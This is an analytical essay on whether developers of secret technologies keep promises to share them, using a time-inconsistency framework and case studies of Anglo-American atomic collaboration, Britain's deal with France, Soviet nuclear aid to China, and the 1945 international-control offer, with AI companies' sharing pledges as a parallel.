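# Do secret technology projects keep their promises of broad distribution?

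## What counts as a promise to share, and how to tell whether it was kept

Developers of powerful technologies often promise, before the technology works, to share the results with others. Governments have made such promises about atomic energy, drug companies about vaccines, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies about the systems they are building now. A distribution promise is a commitment to give people outside a project its knowledge, its products, its profits or a say in its use. The promisor makes the commitment, and the beneficiary is meant to gain from it. Success is the point at which the technology works and holding it exclusively becomes valuable. It is unclear how far beneficiaries can rely on such a promise after success, especially when much of the work happened in secret.

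The record is mixed. During the Second World War, American physicists held back papers on nuclear fission on the understanding that journals would print them later, and the journals did, as APS News recounts in *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" on atomic energy would continue after the war until both countries chose to end it, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. The US State Department later published the text of the agreement.

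### What a promisor can offer, and in what form

A promise to share can cover four things: knowledge, products, money and control. Knowledge includes papers, designs and data, as well as know-how, the practical understanding needed to make something work that patents and papers do not convey. Products are the things people use, such as a vaccine dose or a navigation signal. Money usually means a share of the profits. Control means a say in how the technology is used, through a vote, a veto or a seat on a supervising body.

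Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) made similar distinctions in *Democratising AI*, where they found that AI companies use "democratising" to mean four things: wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits and wider participation in governance. These correspond roughly to products, knowledge, money and control, although participation in development also takes computing power and training. More importantly, they point out that the four can conflict. If the public gets control and prefers to restrict access to some AI systems, honouring the promise of control means withholding knowledge. Similarly, a malicious user could use an AI tool for discovering drugs to find new toxins. Seger and colleagues suggest that a designated operator could run such a tool under restrictions, keeping the knowledge restricted while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them.

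So a promise only to "share the benefits" leaves the promisor free to pick whichever of the four turns out cheapest.

The form of a promise matters about as much as its content, because it determines who can act on a breach. A promise in a speech or blog post is easy to make, and courts rarely enforce it, although some legal systems protect people who reasonably relied on it. The usual penalty for breaking it is therefore embarrassment. A charter, the founding document of a company or nonprofit, binds the directors, but the organisation can often amend it, and members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce it. For an American charity, that job falls mainly to a state attorney general. A contract gives stronger protection to the people who signed it. An outsider can enforce it only as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone the parties intended the contract to benefit, and that can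 be hard to establish.

A licence is permission to use something the licensor owns, such as a patent. Its practical advantage over the other forms is that the beneficiary does not have to go to court to enforce it. They can start using the invention and produce the licence if the owner sues. A statute binds agencies and companies until a legislature repeals it. A treaty binds states, but courts can seldom make a large state comply, and many treaties let their members withdraw.

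### Three kinds of secrecy

Secrecy can cover a project, the know-how inside it, or the promise itself. The consequences differ.

When the whole project is hidden, as the wartime bomb project was, outsiders do not know there is anything to share unless someone inside tells them. They also depend on insiders to learn when the promise's trigger, the event or condition that makes it due, has occurred.

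A project can be very public and still keep its know-how hidden. A company can advertise its product, publish its patents and sell to anyone while nobody outside can repeat what it does. Frontier AI currently looks like this. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that the capabilities of the most advanced systems are opaque to almost everyone outside a few firms, which gives those firms unusual authority over what the technology means to the public. Hidden know-how also allows a deceptive kind of sharing, in which the promisor hands over a package that looks complete and the beneficiary learns that something is missing only when trying to use it.

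Some promises are themselves secret. The 1944 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill, as printed by the US State Department, is headed "top secret". Voters and journalists cannot hold anyone to a promise like that. A legislature can also break it unintentionally, because it doesn't know the promise exists.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is that a project may sincerely promise to share its technology, then find after it succeeds that the promise is no longer worth keeping. The promise helps the project get what it needs from other people, such as money, staff and political permission, but it already has these once it succeeds.

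The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the general version, now known as time inconsistency. Their setting is government policy over two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions the public makes, and S the social goal that everybody agrees on. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

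∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do earlier. By the second period, the government can no longer change that behaviour, so it ignores the term. Unless the term is zero, the plan that was best at the start is no longer the best choice in the second period.

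"Rules Rather than Discretion" uses patents as one of its two everyday examples. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use it, but inventors who foresee this will not spend the money to invent. The other example is a government that says it will build no levees on a flood plain. People expect it to give in once there are houses to protect, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees.

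A promise of broad distribution reverses the patent case, in which the patent office promises exclusivity but is tempted to share. The logic is otherwise the same for a developer that promises to share but is tempted to keep its technology exclusive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, stressed that Kydland and Prescott's result does not depend on any conflict of aims between the government and its citizens. The developer's position is arguably worse, because a company and the people it has promised to share with do have conflicting aims, at least about who gets the money.

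In practice, supporters do respond to promises, although if everybody could foresee the reversal, nobody should give anything in return and promisors would have no reason to make them. Perhaps some promises bind well enough to deserve belief, or perhaps supporters cannot work out what the promisor's incentives will be later, which seems quite likely when the project is secret. Both explanations are probably true in some cases.

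A simple model makes the roles of success and secrecy easier to see. It is only an illustration and the numbers are invented. Let C be the cost of keeping the promise, D the damage to the promisor if people notice a breach, and p the chance that they notice. The expected loss from breaking the promise is p × D, and the promise holds when

p × D ≥ C.

Suppose a firm has promised to license an invention to everyone, and being caught breaking that promise would cost it 100. Keeping the promise costs 10 before the project succeeds, when exclusivity is worth little, and 60 afterward. Outsiders would notice a breach with probability 0.8 if the firm works in the open and 0.3 if it works in secret.

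| Situation | Cost of keeping | Expected loss from breaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before success, open | 10 | 80 | Holds |
| Before success, secret | 10 | 30 | Holds |
| After success, open | 60 | 80 | Holds |
| After success, secret | 60 | 30 | Breaks |

With these numbers, a project would keep its promise if it were only successful or only secret, but would break it if it were both. An enforceable contract that doubled the damage to 200 would be just enough to make the project keep its promise, since 0.3 × 200 = 60. An outside auditor who brought the chance of notice back up to 0.8 would also be enough.

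The firm could also narrow its promise. Narrowing means keeping the words of a promise while reducing what the promisor gives, to whom, or for how long. For example, the firm could license the invention to a quarter of the people it had in mind, at a cost of 15, and still say it was keeping its word. If the chance of a damaging complaint is then only 0.1, the expected loss is 10 and the total is 25, compared with 30 for breaking the promise outright and 60 for keeping it. Narrowing might therefore be the most tempting option.

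The model leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should, and people who want to deliver but cannot. It also leaves out the possibility that success changes D as well as C. A firm that already has its money needs less goodwill, although a famous firm also has more people watching it.

### What promises buy

One assumption of the model is that a promise brings in something useful at the start. Researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied how that happens. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis partly about the worldwide race for high-definition television, argued that once enough people accept that a technology can do something, the promise becomes a requirement and somebody has to make the technology do it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, quote van Lente's formula that technological promises "mobilise attention,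 guide efforts and legitimate actions". Barkett takes a similar claim from Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

However, that research mostly concerns promises that a technology will work, not promises about who will get it. Money and staff make a technology more likely to work, but they don't similarly make a project more likely to share it. If the commitment problem is real, they make sharing less likely, because a project that succeeds has more to lose by sharing. A promise of broad distribution can therefore become harder to keep if it attracts the money and staff that help the project succeed.

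Barkett comes closest to joining the two kinds of promise, by comparing essays that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in autumn 2024 as heads of their AI companies. Altman wrote that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". Barkett reads lines like this as presenting whoever builds the technology as acting for humanity rather than for a firm. Barkett also observes that the poor and the sick appear in both essays as people who will benefit but have no part in writing the vision. This close reading of two texts does not measure whether investors, recruits or regulators believed them. Decades of case studies support the general claim that promises raise money, but there is much less evidence that promises *to share* do so.

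### Judging the outcome

Altman's sentence raises another difficulty. What would count as breaking it?

Political scientists who study election pledges have a workable test for what counts as a promise. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) count a statement as a pledge only if researchers could gather evidence on whether the action or outcome happened, so "We support fair treatment for all" doesn't count. They studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, and their results challenge the common view that parties break their promises.

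In reliability checks by Thomson and colleagues, seven researchers independently sorted 40 pledges into fully, partially or not fulfilled, and pairs agreed 93 percent of the time on average. When nine researchers had to identify the pledges in part of a Canadian party's manifesto, average agreement was only 74 percent. Identifying a promise seems to be harder than judging whether it was kept. Thomson and colleagues also found that parties governing alone kept more pledges than parties in coalitions, which suggests also asking whether whoever made a promise had the power to keep it.

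Much of the work therefore comes before the verdict. Five questions apply to every case:

1. What did the promisor promise: knowledge, products, money or control?
2. To whom?
3. In what form?
4. On what trigger?
5. Who could enforce it?

The trigger for sharing needs particular care, because a promisor who decides when it has occurred can put off the promise indefinitely. Someone other than the promisor can also make that decision. The Physical Review (1940), for example, agreed to hold back a paper on chain reactions by the physicist Leo Szilard until he released it.

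The wording of a promise should come from a document written when the promise was made, if one exists. Brown and Michael describe how people often redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened, and whoever made the promise has a strong incentive to do this.

The verdict is then one of five:

- Kept: the trigger arrived and the beneficiary got what the promisor had promised.
- Kept late: the beneficiary got all of it, but well after it was due. Delay needs its own category because exclusive control is often worth most in the early years.
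- Narrowed: the promisor kept the words and gave less, or gave it to fewer people or for a shorter time.
- Broken: the trigger arrived and the promisor withheld the thing, or cancelled the promise when keeping it began to cost something.
- Never fell due: the trigger did not arrive. Such a promise is evidence of very little, since nobody had to pay for keeping it.

The line between narrowed and broken is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people will draw it in different places.

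Checking whether a company kept a promise depends on what outsiders can see. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government, mostly about safety and security. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the search had found no adequate public document. Wang and colleagues accept that a company might have done the work without disclosing it, and that security can be a good reason not to disclose, so their scores measure disclosure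 at least as much as conduct.

Historical cases have roughly the opposite problem, because nobody has a list of every distribution promise that secret projects made. Wang and colleagues started from a complete list of signatories, so even silent companies got a score. The cases from the atomic bomb to frontier AI are few, and they are included because they are well documented in declassified files, court records, or published contracts. In some, the promise came only after the project had succeeded, or the project was only partly secret, so those serve as comparisons rather than direct tests. Because the sample is small and selected this way, the share of promises kept in it would be meaningless.

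The direction of the bias is uncertain too. Scandals generate documents, so the record probably over-represents broken promises that people noticed. But it omits breaches that nobody noticed, including breaches of promises that were themselves secret. If secrecy lowers the chance of detection, as the model assumes, the most successful breaches are the most likely to be missing.

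## Promises between allies to share the atomic bomb, 1943–1960

Declassified files show that the United States secretly promised to share the atomic bomb with Britain during the Second World War, and that the Soviet Union secretly promised to share it with China in 1957. Each promise was to a single allied government, so this was sharing on a small scale. Both allies were in a strong position to press for what they had been promised, because they had the texts, could complain through their embassies, and knew at once when deliveries stopped. Britain still lost most of what Roosevelt had promised it, and China never got the sample bomb it was promised.

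### What Roosevelt agreed to

British scientists led the field at first. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941. When Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm, partly because they thought they were ahead. A year later, the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then, the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in.

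In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill agreed never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or share information about it with third parties, without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work.

Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would share all information, and scientists working on the same part of the project would share their research fully. Information about the design, construction and operation of large plants was more restricted. The committee would approve special arrangements for sharing it, and only where these helped to finish the project "at the earliest moment". Britain would need this information after the war, when sharing it could no longer be justified as a way to finish the project sooner.

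The fourth clause was worse for Britain because it let the American President set the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, since the United States was paying most of the production costs. Churchill disclaimed any interest in these advantages beyond what the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

The real post-war promise came in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation. Churchill later sent Washington the text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The two leaders agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat, with no exception for large plants. In the same document, they rejected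 a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control.

Both promises came before the first successful test, in July 1945, so they are a fair test of the commitment problem.

### "Full and effective cooperation"

By the end of July 1945, the bomb worked and neither man who had made the promise was in office. Roosevelt had died in April, and British voters had replaced Churchill with Clement Attlee. In November, Attlee went to Washington to meet President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. On the 16th, the three signed a very short memorandum saying they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" and asking the Combined Policy Committee to work out the arrangements.

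Anderson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also signed a longer memorandum to the committee that limited "full and effective cooperation" to basic scientific research. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the US Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, describes it as roughly a preliminary working paper, while the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, takes it as general guidance on carrying out the leaders' memorandum. Patterson also said that the new agreement would replace all of the Quebec Agreement, including the commercial clause, so for a few weeks Britain seemed likely to get better terms than it had in wartime.

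The negotiations then stalled for two reasons, according to Arneson's 1953 State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. First, the Americans said that the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register a new agreement, and that publicity could harm the coming talks on international control. Second, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb, and American officials doubted whether they should help to put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946, the British suggested simply recording the cooperation in the committee's minutes, but the Americans replied that they would have to report that too.

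Attlee protested to Truman, who replied on 20 April. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, quotes the reply. Truman called the November wording "very general" and wrote that nobody had told him it would oblige the United States to help Britain build a plant: "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum." In Arneson's summary of the exchange, Truman held that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. This reading narrowed the promise by excluding what Britain most wanted.

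Attlee replied at length in June. He argued that Britain had put its scientists into the American project in the belief that it would have free use of the results, and had concentrated at home on radar and jet engines instead. He also asked why only the exchange of information should stop when the two countries were still jointly controlling uranium supplies. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Britain could not have built the plants during the war anyway. The second is harder to answer, because the surviving part of the partnership supplied the Americans with ore.

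Truman put off replying because Congress was finishing the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. Brown notes that McMahon's original bill left room for some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the section headed "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information". The final act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, banned sharing "restricted data", civilian as well as military, with penalties up to death. When it took effect in January 1947, British scientists still working in America lost access even to papers they had just written. That same month, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb.

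The Hyde Park promise counts as broken on the verdict scale because the United States alone ended a collaboration that was supposed to end only by agreement between the two countries. The United States first narrowed the November 1945 memorandum and then overrode it by statute.

### How secrecy weakened Britain's claim

Roosevelt kept the Hyde Park promise almost entirely to himself. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government, though his chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, may have known of it. According to a handwritten note on the British copy, Leahy received another copy to hand to Churchill's scientific adviser. When the British raised the aide-mémoire at a committee meeting in June 1945, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British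 code name for the bomb project, had to do with naval guns or boiler tubes.

Because the American copy was missing, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask Britain, the beneficiary, for proof of the promise. Churchill sent a photograph of the document, with a note explaining that a special section of the Air Ministry had taken the photograph and a trusted officer had flown it out. Groves doubted that the document was genuine until the American copy turned up many years later.

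Officials knew the Quebec Agreement better. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Arneson, a junior army officer in 1945, says that he read the papers on it that spring, which were kept in a War Department safe. The public knew nothing about it when, in the autumn of 1945, the British MP Raymond Blackburn alleged that a secret deal at Quebec had given the United States a virtual monopoly of industrial atomic energy. Truman told reporters he did not believe there was any such agreement on peacetime use, according to a news report preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Blackburn had exaggerated, but the agreement's fourth clause did exist.

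Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing that it was breaking a promise. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the Quebec Agreement only in May 1947. Members objected that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and that it was receiving half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo while American plants ran short. They were not upset that the United States had treated Britain badly. Members might have raised the same objections had they known a year earlier, so it is doubtful that telling them then would have saved the promise.

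Britain noticed the breach immediately, whereas in the simple model secrecy hides it. Secrecy instead reduced the damage that followed. Attlee could not appeal to Congress or to American voters without publishing documents that both governments had agreed to keep secret, so his complaint stayed in diplomatic cables. Secrecy also made the old promise hard to renew, because a new agreement might have had to be public.

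### The case for the United States

American officials defended the end of sharing on legal grounds. The Quebec and Hyde Park texts were executive understandings between two leaders, which the Senate had never approved as treaties, and under American law a later statute prevails over such an understanding. When the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in June 1947 that the United States had not observed the two texts, the American ambassador replied that legislation bound his government (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). The law explains why officials stopped sharing, but not why the administration, which had had Churchill's photograph since July 1945, let Congress legislate without seeing it.

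At least one senior British official was privately sympathetic. In 1953 Sir Roger Makins, the ambassador in Washington and a former joint secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, told a State Department official that the wartime agreements were "obviously for the duration of hostilities". MacArthur recorded the conversation in *Points which UK May Raise at Bermuda regarding Atomic Energy Questions*. Makins was trying to head off a quarrel, since Churchill, by then prime minister again, was still bitter about the broken promises. His view of the agreements fits the Quebec Agreement fairly well but not the Hyde Park text, which expressly covers the time after Japan's defeat.

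Churchill's disclaimer at Quebec also weakened the British claim to industrial know-how, although the Hyde Park text a year later covered commercial purposes. Spy cases gave Americans reason to ask whether secrets were safe with Britain. In 1946 a British court convicted Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory.

Truman's own main reason for refusing was the prospect of international control. On 15 November 1945, the same three leaders had publicly called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Truman did not want people to say that they had agreed the next morning to help Britain build another atomic plant. Attlee answered that wartime cooperation could continue until a wider system replaced it. His argument seems right, and the Americans applied the same logic to uranium, which remained under joint control.

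Another study, *Atoms, Pounds and Poor Relations*, suggests that wartime closeness was an illusion, because the two countries no longer shared the same interests once the war ended. This is probably the best short explanation of what happened, but it does little to excuse breaking the promises, since people ask for promises to cover the time when interests diverge.

### Britain's broken promise to France

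Britain was meanwhile breaking its own promise to France. In 1939, a French team under the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie patented inventions for controlling the energy of uranium and assigned the rights to a French state research agency. One of the team, Hans von Halban, escaped to England in June 1940 with France's entire stock of heavy water, a rare material useful in reactors, and with Joliot-Curie's spoken authority to bargain for French interests. In a secret agreement with Halban, the British received free use of the patents and promised to share nuclear information with France after the war.

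The Halban agreement conflicted with the Quebec Agreement, which barred Britain from sharing atomic information with third parties without American consent. When the Americans learned of it in 1944, they objected, and Britain dropped its obligation to France. Anderson and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared alienating the French and suggested promising them a place in the project later, but Churchill refused.

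The main witness to what followed is Groves, who was hostile to the French claim. Isegoria's blog post *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) reprints passages from his memoir. Groves complained that Halban had visited Joliot-Curie in France and passed on vital American findings. In February 1945, by this account, Joliot-Curie warned Anderson that France would have to turn to Russia unless Britain and America eventually let it in. Groves thought this gave France far more bargaining power than its patents deserved. But France did not get into the project, and its government later repudiated the Halban agreement.

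France was in much the same position towards Britain as Britain was towards the United States. It had contributed early, accepted a secret promise in return, and then had no way to enforce it. Britain had made two conflicting promises and kept the one to the stronger partner.

### The Soviet promise to China

The Soviet promise to share the bomb is only a comparison, because the Soviet Union made it eight years after its first test, when it already knew how valuable the bomb was.

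Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, used Chinese and Russian archives and interviews to argue that Soviet help followed Nikita Khrushchev's need for Mao Zedong's political support. Khrushchev first agreed to help with civilian atomic energy in 1954, during the power struggle after Stalin's death. The Soviet government was much slower to help with weapons. In early 1957 it agreed to a limited package of missile training, more than six months after China had asked for much more. By then, Mao's party had helped Moscow through crises in Poland and Hungary.

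In June 1957, Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him and failed. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, went to China on 5 July to win Mao's backing, which Mao gave. By 22 July, the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing was telling the Chinese that Moscow would help with new military technology. On 15 October, the Soviet Union signed an agreement to supply China with a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles. The Soviet negotiator said his government had never offered anyone such an agreement before.

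Shen and Xia infer Khrushchev's motive largely from this timing. They say they "strongly believe" it, but do not claim that a document proves it. But the same sequence of political trouble, Chinese support and new aid happened more than once, which makes coincidence less likely.

Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened in the summer of 1958, when China, without consulting Moscow, shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan. China also delayed handing over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. By then Khrushchev was secure at home and needed Mao less.

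Soviet officials stalled without refusing outright. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the model bomb, complained that the storeroom was not secure enough, then approved an improved version and still sent nothing. By one Russian account, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them.

In June 1959, the month the model bomb was due, the Soviet Union told China it would delay the transfer. The Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives the full text of the message. Soviet leaders wrote that they were close to a treaty with the United States and Britain banning nuclear tests, and that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned of the transfer. They added that China would not need the design data for at least two years, because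 it would take that long to produce material for a bomb, and that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect it in the meantime. The two parties could decide "how we should jointly act" once Western intentions were clear.

Soviet leaders replaced a delivery date with a future decision that they could block. China's leaders treated the letter as a refusal and code-named their own bomb project "596" after the letter's date, June 1959.

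The shelling of Jinmen fits the timing of the reversal better than the test-ban talks, which were real but cannot be the whole explanation. Moscow had been campaigning against nuclear tests since 1956 and signed the 1957 agreement anyway, and in April 1958 Khrushchev was still assuring the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the model would come quickly. Shen and Xia think that Khrushchev at first meant the suspension as a warning, since other military aid continued, including a large naval agreement in February 1959. After a bitter quarrel between the two leaderships that October, the remaining nuclear help came to an end. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left China in August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. The Soviet Union never sent the model bomb it had promised.

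The Soviet Union had delivered much else by then. China had a research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) and R-2 missiles, which the Soviet army had already retired. A Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, while Russian sources put the number at 640. Of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete by September 1960. Nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Soviet experts had lectured on how a bomb works, but their orders restricted them to a 1951 design.

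China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have done so that year without the Soviet agreements, although the Soviet withdrawal probably delayed the test. Aleksei Brezhnev, then a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to supply the model a blunder. The refusal came too late to stop China from building the bomb, and it deprived Moscow of its leverage.

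Britain had likewise come away from the Manhattan Project with know-how. Four members of its mission became group leaders at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and another British scientist there, William Penney, went on to lead the British weapon programme. The British had gaps in their knowledge, notably in working with plutonium metal, but Congress could not take back what they had already learned. In both cases, the beneficiary kept the know-how its people had gained on the job but lost what the other party had put off delivering.

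### Did sharing return once the beneficiary had something to offer?

Britain eventually regained nuclear cooperation. If it did so only when it had something to trade, the wartime promises probably had very little effect by then.

| Year | What Britain could offer | American need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Wartime contributions, already made | Low | Congress ends technical exchange |
| 1948 | Uranium stocks | High | Limited exchange |
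| 1952 | A tested atomic bomb | Low | Very little |
| 1958 | A tested hydrogen bomb and closer defence cooperation | High | Exchange of weapons information |

The 1948 deal is the clearest evidence that the United States shared atomic information in exchange for something it needed. In July 1946, the two countries had agreed to split new uranium ore equally, and Britain soon held far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Arneson lists five objectives that Washington set when it reopened talks in November 1947, and four of them concern uranium. The talks led to a modus vivendi, or working arrangement, in January 1948. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement, including the British veto, and gave the United States most of the available ore. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson admits that, in practice, the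 United States was more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

Uranium was one cause. Another was that American officials had given up on the United Nations talks by then, which removed Truman's main objection. But Washington still did not offer Britain the plant information that Attlee had asked for in 1946, which suggests that this objection had not been the chief obstacle.

Britain also seems to have kept its side of the new arrangement. Later in 1948, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission raised the alarm about British work on plutonium. Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, advised the Secretary of Defense that the British had not broken the January agreement. Keeping to it did little to help Britain when it pressed for full collaboration in 1949, after the first Soviet test, because the United States already had its uranium. In early 1950, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the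 British programme who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which ended any chance of a joint programme.

The years from 1952 to 1957 suggest that having something to offer was not enough to secure cooperation. In January 1952, Churchill went to Washington hoping to shame the Truman administration into sharing, and came home with nothing tangible. Britain tested an atomic bomb that October, but this brought it few practical benefits for five years. The United States had plenty of bombs and did not need British ones.

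American needs changed in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the American military felt vulnerable. Britain's new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that their countries pool their efforts, and the two leaders soon issued a Declaration of Common Purpose. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb that November. In 1958, Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow the sharing of weapon design information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons, a condition that only Britain met. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

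Congress therefore required an ally to have managed largely without American help before it could receive any. Warmer relations between the two leaders and Britain's value as a base for American aircraft and missiles also mattered, so the hydrogen bomb was not the only reason Britain got help. The 1958 agreement is better described as a new bargain than as the Hyde Park promise kept late, since Britain had paid for two generations of weapons in the meantime.

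China is another exception to the pattern. It had a bomb by 1964 and could have offered Moscow a great deal as an ally, but the two governments had become rivals, and Soviet nuclear help did not resume.

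## The offer to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

On 15 November 1945, Truman, Attlee and King publicly offered to share basic atomic science with every country that shared its own, and industrial details once the world had safeguards against bombs. This offer was much larger than the memorandum on working together that they signed the next day. They made it three months after Hiroshima, when their governments already held a monopoly and knew it was valuable. The offer is therefore a test of whether monopolists keep conditional promises, but it is weak evidence about promises made before a project succeeds.

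### Proposals made before the bomb worked

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped to England in 1943 and joined the project, proposed international control in a secret memorandum in July 1944, before the bomb had been built. He later published extracts in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). He wanted the wartime allies to agree on controls early, and thought other countries would accept far-reaching ones if the new industry were opened to them "without excluding any nation". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode as a precedent for governing AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Bohr did not explain how the controls would work.

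Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt. In September the two leaders rejected the idea in the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, which also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, came to a similar view after talking with Roosevelt that month. In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush told his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". Bush suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb between America and Britain and use it to control the peace. On 30 September, Bush and Conant warned Stimson in a paper that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors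 could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson sent the paper to Roosevelt. The blog post *Biological Warfare* (2012) adds that Bush and Conant also worked on rules for germ weapons, partly as a trial balloon for the rules they wanted for the bomb.

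Nobody with the power to make a promise made one in 1944. But the proposals from that year show that well-informed people already wanted to share the science and withhold the manufacturing methods, so this distinction predated the project's success. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Stimson told Truman that the United States should disclose no secrets until international control was established.

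### The declaration of 15 November 1945

Truman read the declaration (Truman Library, 1945) to reporters with the other two leaders beside him. In the first clause, the leaders accepted that no nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb. In the third, they warned that no system of safeguards would "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against a country bent on aggression.

In the fourth and fifth clauses, the leaders offered to exchange scientists and fundamental scientific information with any nation that would "fully reciprocate". They said the basic information needed for peaceful uses was already public, and that they intended to release more as it became available.

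Much of what was already public was in the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project released days after Hiroshima. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to mark the limit of what people could say. Wu judged in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, that the Smyth Report gave too little to help a rival build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on later histories, disagree. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet readers noticed that the second edition left out a remark about an unexpected problem in the American reactors. The later evidence seems better, so the Soviet Union gained something useful from the part of the offer that had no conditions.

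The sixth clause was more restrictive. Because industrial plants and bomb plants used largely the same methods, the leaders would share industrial details only when the world could devise "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use, and only with other United Nations members that reciprocated. The seventh and eighth clauses proposed a UN commission to work out the safeguards and how to eliminate atomic weapons. The commission would proceed by stages, starting with exchanges of scientists, followed by a full account of the world's raw materials.

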